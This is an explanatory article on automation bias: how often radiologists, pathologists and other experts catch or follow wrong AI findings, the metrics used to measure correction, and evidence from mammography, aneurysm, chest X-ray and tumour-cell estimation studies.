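# How well clinicians and analysts correct wrong intermediate findings from AI

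## What is an AI intermediate finding, and how is its correction measured?

An AI intermediate finding is an output of an AI system that a trained person should check before it feeds a final decision. Hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies use findings such as a mark on a scan, a cell count, a credit score or a vehicle flagged in a satellite picture. This arrangement assumes that the person will notice and correct errors in the output. Since the 1990s, psychologists, physicians and computer scientists have measured how often that happens.

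When a patient has a magnetic resonance (MRI) scan of the arteries in the head, software can search the images for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst and bleed. The software outlines a spot on one artery, and a radiologist decides whether it is an aneurysm or something harmless, such as a loop in the vessel. The radiologist then signs a report recommending no follow-up, another MRI scan, or an angiogram, in which a doctor threads a catheter into the arteries and injects dye. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, reproduced most of this sequence with nine radiologists and a commercial program. The outline is the intermediate finding, and the recommendation is the final decision. If the software outlines a harmless loop and the radiologist accepts it as an aneurysm, the patient may undergo an unnecessary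 invasive test. The radiologist may also overlook a real aneurysm that the software fails to outline.

### Advice and editable components

Most experiments treat the AI's output as advice, which the expert sees before giving their own answer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes the conventional arrangement in hospitals as one in which the system produces an output and the clinician accepts, rejects or modifies it. The software does not recompute anything in response to the clinician's decision.

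A few experiments let the expert edit a component from which the system then computes its answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) showed 28 pathology experts an AI estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image, which the software had calculated by finding and classifying individual cells. The pathologists then entered their own percentage, so this was an advice experiment. It would have been an editing experiment if they had relabelled a misclassified cell and the program had recalculated the percentage. Concept bottleneck models allow this kind of editing. They first predict named features that a person can read and change, then compute an answer from those features.

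An advice experiment needs to measure only the expert's answer, but an editing experiment must also establish whether a corrected component leads the system to a correct result.

### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

The research began in aviation, where computers had taken over tasks such as calculating fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied pilots of aircraft with electronic displays and described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it.

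In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they kept a moving target centred, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 of the same six for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although Skitka had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so exaggerated faith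 in it does not explain this.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, answering 88.67% correctly against 83.68% without it. An aid can raise total accuracy and still cause errors that its users would not have made alone. A single accuracy figure doesn't show those errors, which is the main reason to measure the correction of wrong outputs separately.

Related research examined complacency, in which operators pay less attention when they have other manual tasks to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explained both complacency and automation bias with a single account based on attention. By then, a similar problem had appeared in medicine with clinical decision support, software that interprets heart tracings or warns of dangerous prescriptions. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% compared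 with no support, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. When the software gave no alert, participants also missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than those without software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita later applied the same two types of error to driver assistance and missile defence in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024).

Anchoring is a related effect: the pull of a number or category already seen on a later estimate. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice, which is the distance the expert moved divided by the distance to the advice:

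weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates tumour cells at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 0.5, because the pathologist moved halfway to the AI's estimate. A value of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the AI, and 1 means that the pathologist adopted its estimate completely. The measure is undefined when the first estimate matches the AI's.

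Rosbach and colleagues note that giving half the weight to well-intentioned and independent advice is generally rational, so moving towards the AI's estimate is not in itself a mistake. Whether it does harm depends on the final estimate. They scored each estimate by whether it fell on the correct side of 25%, the tumour share that direct DNA sequencing requires. If the true share in the example is 20%, the pathologist has moved from a right answer to a wrong one. But a pathologist who goes from 35% to 55% when the truth is 30% is still scored as right, despite the much larger error, because both estimates are above 25%.

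### What to count

Four measures recur in this literature under various names, and each has its own denominator.

The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong AI findings that the expert replaces with right ones. In an advice experiment, where nobody edits the AI's output, the equivalent is the share of wrong outputs after which the expert still answers correctly. The wrong-edit rate, w, is the share of right AI findings that the expert turns into wrong ones. The edit rate is the share of all AI findings that the expert changes, rightly or wrongly. When the AI recommends a whole decision, such as refusing a loan, departing from the recommendation is usually called an override, and the override rate is an edit rate for decisions. An overturned judgement is an expert judgement that was right before the AI's advice and wrong after it.

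If e is the AI's own error rate, then the errors that remain after checking are the wrong findings the expert left wrong plus the right findings the expert spoiled:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose the AI produces 1,000 findings and 50 are wrong, so e is 5%. The expert fixes 30 of the 50 and makes 10 of the 950 correct ones wrong. The correction rate is 30 in 50, or 60%, and the wrong-edit rate is 10 in 950, or about 1.05%. The first term of the formula is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%, and the second is 0.95 × 0.0105, or about 1%. After review, 30 findings are wrong, including 20 errors that the expert missed and 10 new ones. The expert changed 40 findings, so the edit rate is 4%.

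That 4% is the figure a hospital or bank can most easily obtain, since the software can log every change. It is compatible with very different results. Three experts who each change 40 of the same 1,000 findings might leave the following:

| | Wrong findings fixed | Right findings spoiled | Edit rate | Correction rate | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 30 | 10 | 4% | 60% | 30 |
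| Second expert | 40 | 0 | 4% | 80% | 10 |
| Third expert | 10 | 30 | 4% | 20% | 70 |

The third expert leaves more errors than the AI made. If the AI had made 400 errors instead of 50, an expert who changed 40 findings, all correctly, would still leave 360 errors. An edit rate does not measure errors in findings that nobody changed. It can also include changes from one wrong value to another, which do not count as corrections.

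The value of e depends on the unit. Kim and colleagues point out that where a disease is rare, even an accurate test yields more false alarms than true ones. They put the prevalence of brain aneurysms at 2%. At that rate, software that flags 90% of patients with an aneurysm and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would, among 1,000 patients, flag 18 of the 20 who have one and 98 of the 980 who do not. It would classify 90% of patients correctly, but 98 of its 116 flags would be wrong, compared with 2 of the 884 unmarked scans. Checking flags is therefore quite a different task from checking unmarked scans, and a correction rate that pools wrong flags with missed aneurysms does not show how well radiologists do either task.

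Counting overturned judgements also requires knowing the expert's answers without AI. Suppose that the expert, reading alone, gets 40 of the 50 cases with wrong AI findings right. After seeing the AI's output, the expert keeps 28 of those 40 right answers and abandons 12. Of the other ten cases, the expert gets two right on a second look and eight wrong again. The correction rate is still 60%, but the expert would have made eight of the 20 remaining errors without AI. The 12 overturned judgements are 1.2% of all cases, 24% of the AI's errors, and 30% of the cases with wrong AI findings that the expert got right alone.

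Published figures use more than one of these denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divide by all AI-aided estimates, which gives the smallest of the three percentages. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini compare the right judgements that clinicians overturned after wrong advice, which they call misuse, with the right judgements that clinicians kept despite it. This is closer to how the 30% was calculated. They also count disuse, in which a clinician keeps a wrong answer even though the AI offered the right one.

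Like the edit rate, two other common measures don't account for whether the AI was right. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch rate is the share of first answers that people change after seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported the agreement rate and eight the switch rate. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) found agreement of up to 81% in four medical studies, while the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied widely. Much of any agreement comes from cases where the expert and the AI had the same answer from the start, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that these cases don't show whether the expert relied on the AI.

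Composite scores need careful interpretation for a different reason. Cabitza and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance is a share of all cases, but a case in which clinician and AI were both right throughout counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician's confidence rose. A clinician who starts at the top of the confidence scale cannot score on such a case. The pooled figure of 28% is therefore not a correction rate, and it does not mean that clinicians handled the other 72% of cases badly.

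### How researchers obtain the numbers

Calculating c and w requires knowing which findings are wrong. Many experiments therefore use planted errors, which researchers put into the AI's output on purpose. Some researchers invent the whole output, as Cabitza and colleagues did when they simulated an AI that was 80% accurate on knee scans. Kim and colleagues instead searched a radiology archive for real mistakes by a program in routine use, and chose ten scans with at least one false mark and ten with only true ones. Inventing errors lets researchers control their number and kind, but real errors are more likely to resemble what a radiologist will see at work.

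The answer that readers are scored against can itself be uncertain. *Automation bias in action*, a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, used tissue samples or three years of follow-up to establish the correct answer. The aneurysm study relied on the agreement of two senior neuroradiologists and had a catheter angiogram for only one of its 20 patients, so correcting the AI nearly always meant agreeing with those two doctors.

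In a crossover reader study, each expert reads the same cases with and without AI, with a gap of some weeks (the washout) so that memory of the images fades. Kim and colleagues left at least four weeks, and in each session gave every reader AI for one half of the cases and not for the other. Without that balancing, practice or drift between the rounds could account for part of any change, as it could for the NHS readers and the pathologists, who all worked alone first and with AI second. Experts also sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings. Rosbach and colleagues had no second unaided round, so some of the judgements they count as overturned might have changed without any AI.

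Asking people for a first answer just before showing them the AI's advice avoids the gap. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this order. But people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it. Cabitza and colleagues' studies all used this order, and clinicians kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements. Kim and colleagues used the opposite order, telling their radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the original images, and results from the two orders are not interchangeable.

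Field audits examine systems in actual use. The auditor takes the records of a hospital or lender, counts the changes that clinicians or analysts made to the AI's findings, and compares those changes with later outcomes or with a second expert's reading of a sample. The stakes and the error rate are those of real work. However, outcomes are often missing for the findings that nobody questioned, which are needed to calculate the correction rate.

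A low correction rate is easy to misread without the unaided baseline, which is how the same experts do on the same cases without AI, because AI tends to fail on cases that people find hard too. The 60 mammograms in the NHS study included 14 on which the AI had marked something although there was no cancer. The readers' median specificity on these, the share of cancer-free cases that they correctly cleared, was only 39% with the AI's marks on display. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the unaided figure as 21%, so the low specificity with AI is not evidence of automation bias. On the 14 examinations where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, was 71% alone and 39% with AI, which is evidence of harm. In the aneurysm study, too, radiologists reading without AI were less than certain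 in 34 of 90 ratings that the falsely marked spots were clean.

Errors are also far more common in test sets than in daily practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, makes this objection to a well-known mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, the AI was simulated and no patient's care depended on the answer. In the NHS study the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. The effect on the results is unclear. Readers who see a wrong suggestion every few minutes may learn to doubt the AI, which would make the experiment overstate how many errors they would catch in practice. But they may also look less carefully because no patient is at risk, which would make it understate the number. Some researchers also build readers' trust in the AI before showing them errors. Dratsch and colleagues made their first ten suggestions correct, and Kim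 and colleagues opened with five true aneurysms.

People who know they are being tested may also search differently. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. With AI, they covered less of the breast and looked longer at suspicious areas, but Diagnostic Imaging (2025) noted that the unusually high number of cancers in the set may have contributed to the change. Kim and colleagues tried to limit such effects by not telling their readers the study's design or the makeup of the scan set.

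Most experiments on reliance recruit lay people to avoid the cost of experts, as 20 of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review did. Their results may not apply to a radiologist with 15 years of practice. Experiments with trained readers are more relevant but small. Kim and colleagues had three radiologists at each level of experience, so each figure they give for how one level responded to false marks is based on 30 ratings.

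## Do radiologists reject wrong marks and categories on images?

Radiologists grade mammograms (breast X-rays) on a scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). Its main categories run from 1 for a normal image, through 3 for a finding that is probably harmless, to 5 for one that is very probably cancer. Doctors use the category, which is not itself a diagnosis, to help decide whether a woman goes back to routine screening, returns early for another image or has a biopsy.

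### Wrong categories on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what radiologists do when software suggests the wrong category in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists categorised 50 mammograms with simulated suggestions that they believed came from a real AI system. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right category after a right suggestion | Right category after a wrong suggestion | Implied error rate on the 40 test mammograms |
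|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

After a wrong suggestion, the average inexperienced radiologist gave the right category for two or three of the 12 mammograms, and the average very experienced one for five or six. The last column applies the formula for the final error rate to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists would have made fewer errors by copying every suggestion, since only 30% were wrong. They did not always copy, because they gave the wrong category to about a fifth of the mammograms with a right suggestion. Some of their errors after wrong suggestions may also have been a wrong category other than the one suggested.

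Every radiologist saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so there is no unaided baseline to show how many judgements the suggestions overturned. The gap of 60 points for inexperienced radiologists may combine two effects, because right suggestions could have raised their accuracy above its unaided level and wrong ones could have lowered it. If they would have categorised half of the mammograms correctly without help, each effect was about 30 points. If they would have categorised 70% correctly, right suggestions added about 10 points and wrong ones took away about 50. The lack of a baseline also weakens the comparison between levels of experience, because very experienced radiologists may have resisted the wrong suggestions better or may just have been better at categorising those 12 images.

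Still, difficult images are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the researchers could attach a wrong suggestion to any image. The errors also tended to follow the suggestions, which difficulty alone would not explain. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

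Part of the effect may be ordinary deference to advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. The size of the effect also varies a good deal between experiments. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in 36.1% of 180 readings, and less often when the software added a heatmap.

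### Missed cancers and false alarms

*Automation bias in action*, an eye-tracking study that Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published in full in *Radiology* in July 2026, has the baseline that the earlier experiment lacks. Its ten readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, first read the 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read them again with Lunit, a commercial program that outlines suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. The program displayed every region that scored at least 10. The set included 14 missed cancers, 14 false alarms, 26 correctly marked cancers and only six cancer-free cases with no mark.

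The median reader found ten of the 14 missed cancers alone and five or six with the program's help, a fall in median sensitivity from 71% to 39%. Of the 14 women with false alarms, the median reader cleared three alone and five or six with the program's help, a rise in median specificity from 21% to 39%.

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes from the second result that radiologists' scepticism towards AI marks is reasonably well calibrated. This interpretation is generous, because even with AI the readers would have recalled more than half of these healthy women for further tests.

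Readers can easily check a false mark by looking at the outlined spot and comparing it with the other view of the same breast. When the program misses a cancer, they have no marked spot to check and can correct the error only by searching the whole image as carefully as they would without the program. This difference could explain why readers were better at rejecting false marks than at making up for missing ones. It does not explain why they did better with a false mark than with no AI, since dismissing the mark should only have returned them to their unaided level.

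An example that AuntMinnie reproduces suggests a reason. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when they worked without the program. The program placed three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and only two readers marked a region when they could see those marks. The low scores may have reassured the readers, as may the lack of marks on other spots that had worried them the first time. If the program made readers less willing to recall a woman without a strong signal from it, that change alone would lead to fewer false recalls on cancer-free images and more missed cancers on images where the program left the cancer unmarked. The readers' habits could also have drifted between the two rounds, making them more reluctant to recall.

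The gaze data are consistent with the errors, but the differences are small. On images with missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On false alarms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. The readers' gaze did not change on images where the program was right. Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses", and the breast radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, concludes that the visual search itself shrank.

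Yet over a 25-second reading, the difference in fixations on missed cancers is less than one, which seems too small to explain four or five extra misses in 14. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. An average over a whole image could also hide a failure to look where the cancer was.

The radiologists in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* also narrowed their gaze with AI, but they detected cancer more accurately, so a shift in gaze is not harmful in itself. Concentrating on marked areas saves effort when the marks are in the right places.

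Marks also take up readers' time. The NHS readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases with no marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more. Taib and colleagues therefore advise manufacturers to reduce missed cancers first, since readers may dismiss false marks, but to do so without adding marks. A manufacturer cannot meet both requests just by changing the score at which a program marks an image. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies covering 447,676 screening examinations, shows the size of this trade-off for Transpara, a program that scores examinations from 1 to 10. Lowering its threshold from 9 to 3 reduced the pooled proportion of false negatives from 0.12% to 0.02% but raised that of false positives from 10.77% to 71.83%.

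Besides being small, the study tested only one company's program, with readers who had little experience of working with AI. It also included only six cancer-free cases without a mark, too few to show how readers handle such cases, which make up most of a screening reader's work.

### Chest X-rays and earlier detection software

Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich came closer to ordinary work by using 1,200 consecutive patients instead of a selection rich in errors. At least in this design, the AI programs made mistakes at the rate they would in a hospital. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, five radiologists with one to six years' experience read every patient's chest X-rays five times, once alone and once with each of four commercial AI programs, with 14 days between readings. They looked for five kinds of abnormality, including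 fluid around the lung and small nodules in it.

None of the four programs consistently improved accuracy. For fluid and nodules, several pairings of a radiologist with a program were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because the radiologist reported more abnormalities that were not there. Four of the five radiologists still felt more confident with AI, and three read faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case. Some also asked senior colleagues for help less often, which could remove a second check when their own readings have become less accurate.

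The extra false positives suggest that these radiologists accepted wrong marks, although the published summary does not give a correction rate. The reference standard makes this somewhat less certain, because it was the final clinical report, supplemented by computed tomography (CT) results only for patients who had them. If a program marked a real nodule that the report had missed, and the patient had no CT scan, a radiologist who agreed with the program would have been counted as wrong.

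*The message matters* describes an "over-reliance effect" in experiments with computer-aided detection (CAD), an older type of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. People missed fewer cancers when CAD marked the right place. When it marked the wrong place or failed to mark a cancer, they missed more than people without CAD. False marks also led to more false alarms and unnecessary recalls.

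American clinics adopted CAD widely, but Pesapane notes that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the benefit everyone had assumed. The losses on missed cancers in Nottingham match that older result, but the gain on false alarms conflicts with it. One possible reason is that Lunit scores each mark, so readers can discount those with low scores.

### What happens at the error rates of real screening

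The objection that test sets contain far more errors than daily practice mainly concerns how often errors occur, not how readers respond to each one. If readers respond in a clinic much as they do in a laboratory, a screening programme that adopts AI should miss a few extra cancers that the AI fails to mark, but detect a larger extra number that it marks correctly. Large screening studies from 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern fairly well.

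Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany, where two radiologists read each examination independently. Each radiologist could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI. The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. For the most suspicious ones, it showed no assessment until the radiologist had reached a verdict. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious, the viewer then showed an alert with the region outlined, and the radiologist accepted or rejected it.

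After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

The alerts allow a rough estimate of how often radiologists correct false marks in daily practice. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and rejected 1,156 of them. Of the 1,077 they accepted, 541 led to a recall and 204 to a diagnosis of cancer. If none of the rejected alerts marked a cancer, 2,029 alerts were false and the radiologists rejected 57% of those immediately. The other 536 accepted alerts ended without a recall, generally after a conference in which several radiologists discuss a suspicious case, which brings the share of false alerts stopped before a recall to 83%. Both percentages are upper limits, because any cancer among the rejected alerts would lower them. Much of the correction came from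 a second stage of review that the laboratory experiments did not include.

Normal tags may also have led radiologists to miss cancers. The software computed tags for every woman but displayed them only in the AI viewer, so radiologists in the control group could not see them. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or 12.9 per 100,000. Those in the control group found 25 among 107,164, or 23.3 per 100,000. Reliance on the tags would produce such a difference. Radiologists in the AI group also spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on those the software left unclassified.

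This evidence is only suggestive. The radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and they used it more for examinations that the software considered normal, so the two groups of tagged examinations may have differed from the start. Images without cancer are also quicker to read. There were only 45 cancers in all, so by a simple calculation the ratio between the two rates could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.0.

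Suppose, though, that the tags caused the entire difference. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among the tagged examinations, 16 more than they did. But radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting alerts, though the second radiologist might have found some of these anyway. AI errors could therefore influence radiologists in this programme as strongly as they did in Nottingham, and the programme could still find many more cancers with AI than without it.

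Checking the examinations that the AI tagged as normal may have added little. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had this tag, and about 1% of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything, and recalls would have fallen by 15%.

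The German radiologists chose when to use AI, so a randomised trial is better evidence of its overall effect. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In the AI group, two radiologists read only the examinations with the top score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest with the AI's marks available. This should make omission errors more likely, because only one radiologist could catch a cancer with a lower AI score, compared with two in standard screening.

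Cancers that screening misses often show up as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. In the trial, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The confidence interval for the ratio of the interval cancer rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are consistent with a modest increase with AI but not a large one.

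*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a smaller German study, offers a way to estimate how losses and gains might balance. Two radiologists did their first reading of each examination without seeing the AI's output, so the result shows what people and software find independently. Among 15,356 women, the two radiologists found 105 cancers between them. The software found ten that both radiologists had missed, but missed 13 that at least one had found.

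Suppose the radiologists had seen the AI's output, and it had reduced their detection of those 13 cancers in the same proportion as in Nottingham, where detection fell from 71 to 39. They would have found about seven of the 13, six fewer, while the software flagged ten new ones. The programme would find four more cancers overall if the radiologists accepted all ten.

A count of cancers doesn't show how dangerous each one is. Nine of the ten cancers that only the software found were invasive, and all nine were a low-risk type. Four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. A programme could therefore find more cancers but still miss some of the most dangerous. The MASAI results are somewhat reassuring on this point, since the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the control group (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48).

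In one trial, radiologists may have trusted the AI too little. ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 54,991 women, used AI as an independent third reader, and the cases it flagged went to the radiologists' conference. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the conference recalled 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone. Yet 22% of the women recalled after a flag from the AI alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist alone. The radiologists were good at rejecting the AI's false alarms, but since so many of the AI-flagged women they recalled had cancer, they had probably rejected some cancers too.

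None of these programmes planted errors or measured how often radiologists who could see the AI's output found cancers it had left unmarked. The good overall results therefore do not prove that radiologists correct such errors well. The results come largely from software that makes few errors, and from the conferences and second readers used alongside it.

### How far experience protects

Experience most clearly helps radiologists reject false marks. In the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists rated falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced radiologists went from 18 to 14, and very experienced radiologists stayed at 19. The three groups cleared these scans about equally often without AI, so the difference between them with AI comes from how they responded to the marks. The mammography experiment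 by Dratsch and colleagues could not support this conclusion because it had no unaided baseline.

The rest of the evidence on false marks is consistent with this. The NHS readers, who had a median of 14 years in the job, did no worse on false alarms with AI than without it, while the Munich radiologists, none of whom had more than six years' experience, reported more false positives. However, these studies involved different tasks and programs, and the groups of very experienced radiologists were tiny, with three in the aneurysm study and five in the experiment with BI-RADS categories. Experience gave only partial protection in the BI-RADS experiment. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, still gave the wrong category after more than half of the wrong suggestions. A suggested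 category may be harder to dismiss than an outline because it is a conclusion about the whole image and gives no particular spot to inspect.

Experience seems to protect much less against missing marks than against false ones. The NHS readers were experienced specialists, and they lost nearly half of their sensitivity on the cancers that the program had missed. No study here compares novices with experts on this kind of error, so novices might do even worse. But the skill of recognising that a marked shadow is harmless would not help much in finding a cancer that the program left unmarked.

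Less specialised doctors may gain the most from AI, so hospitals cannot solve the problem by giving it only to their most experienced staff. Pesapane describes another study from July 2026 in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. Hall quotes an editorial on the Nottingham study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to an AI performing well might not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine changes the AI's performance. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients.

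Experienced clinicians may also lose skill after they start using AI. Sánchez reports a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for precancerous bowel growths called adenomas. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall.

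## Do pathologists correct wrong cell counts and tissue estimates?

Before a laboratory searches a tumour's DNA for mutations, a pathologist estimates the percentage of cells in the tissue sample that are tumour cells. The other cells, such as immune cells, contribute healthy DNA that dilutes the tumour's. Each genetic test needs a minimum share of tumour DNA to work reliably, so the percentage determines whether a sample is suitable. It is an intermediate finding because doctors act on the test result rather than the percentage itself, but a wrong percentage can make that result unreliable.

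Suppose a test needs at least 25% tumour cells and a sample has 15%. If the pathologist estimates 35%, the laboratory runs the test and may miss a mutation, and the doctor may then choose the wrong treatment. Rosbach and colleagues consider underestimates generally less serious.

### Why experts disagree

Pathologists estimate by eye because counting cells one by one, though more accurate, takes too long for routine work. They have to judge the number of tumour cells, ignoring the area they cover. This is difficult because tumour cells are often much larger than the surrounding immune cells, so a tumour can fill most of an image but contain a minority of the cells in it. Laboratories also lack a standard method, and pathologists get little formal training in the task.

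The resulting disagreements are large. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two pathologists differed by more than 20 percentage points on 51 of 136 slides. Four pathologists' estimates for one image ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Digital counting of tissue cells for molecular analysis*, two pathologists and a trainee agreed moderately with one another but poorly with the true cell counts. One of the pathologists judged 11 samples to have less than 20% tumour cells, while the trainee judged 23 samples from the same set to be below that level. Experts this uncertain have little basis for overruling a wrong software estimate, although an accurate one would help them a lot.

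### Right estimates overturned by wrong advice

The main evidence on wrong estimates comes from the experiment with 28 pathology experts introduced earlier. The three papers from it analyse the same 560 AI-aided estimates, so they cannot independently confirm one another. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, counted overturned judgements. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, examined errors shared by the expert and the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* then added a model of anchoring.

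Each participant estimated the percentage in 20 images alone and, two weeks later, in the same images with AI. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The AI was a real program that the researchers had trained on one collection of breast cancer images and then used on breast and bowel cancer images from three collections. It was very accurate on about half of these images and made substantial errors on the rest. Participants saw the AI's percentage and one example each of a cell it had classified as tumour and as normal. They could also choose to see a coloured dot on every cell it had detected.

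With AI, the average distance between participants' estimates and the true percentage fell from about 14.4 points to 12.0. In 67 cases, a participant's first estimate was on the opposite side of the 25% threshold from the AI's, and the participant then switched to the AI's side. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. The 38 switches away from a correct judgement make up 7% of the 560 estimates that participants made with AI.

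The share of wrong advice that overturned a right judgement must have been higher than 7%. All 28 participants saw the same AI estimate for each image. If the AI put four images on the wrong side of the threshold, participants saw wrong advice 112 times, and it overturned a right judgement in 34% of those cases. With eight such images, the figure would be 17%. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% that a 2012 review found in other medical fields, and they take this as a sign that the effect is robust. But this kind of rate depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, so the match could be a coincidence.

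Harmful switches could outnumber helpful ones even though the average error fell, because most improvements did not carry an estimate across the threshold.

### How strongly the AI's number pulls

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the participant's own first estimate and the AI's. These weights fitted the 560 cases best:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

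The full model also has a constant and an adjustment for each participant, which this example leaves out. Suppose the pathologist's first estimate is 20%, which is correct, and the AI's estimate is 45%. The pathologist's estimate contributes 0.55 × 20 = 11 points and the AI's contributes 0.44 × 45 = 19.8 points. The final estimate is therefore about 31%, and the pathologist would now wrongly accept the sample for the test.

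Participants discounted bad advice somewhat. When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than their own, the weights were 0.26 for their own estimate and 0.74 for the AI's. When the AI's was further from the truth, the weights were 0.64 and 0.30. Perhaps participants could see that some of the coloured dots were on the wrong cells, or the number looked implausible. But even with the second set of weights and that model's constant of 2.2, the final estimate in the example is 28.5%, still above the threshold.

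The weights probably overstate the AI's influence. If a pathologist's first estimate was unusually far off, a second look at the image will tend to bring it closer to the truth, and therefore closer to any accurate AI estimate, even if the pathologist ignores the AI. This improvement would raise the weight although the AI had no influence. The problem is worst for the weight of 0.74, which comes from cases selected because the first estimate was worse than the AI's. It is less serious for the weight of 0.30 for bad advice, although an image that misled the AI could also have misled pathologists on a second look.

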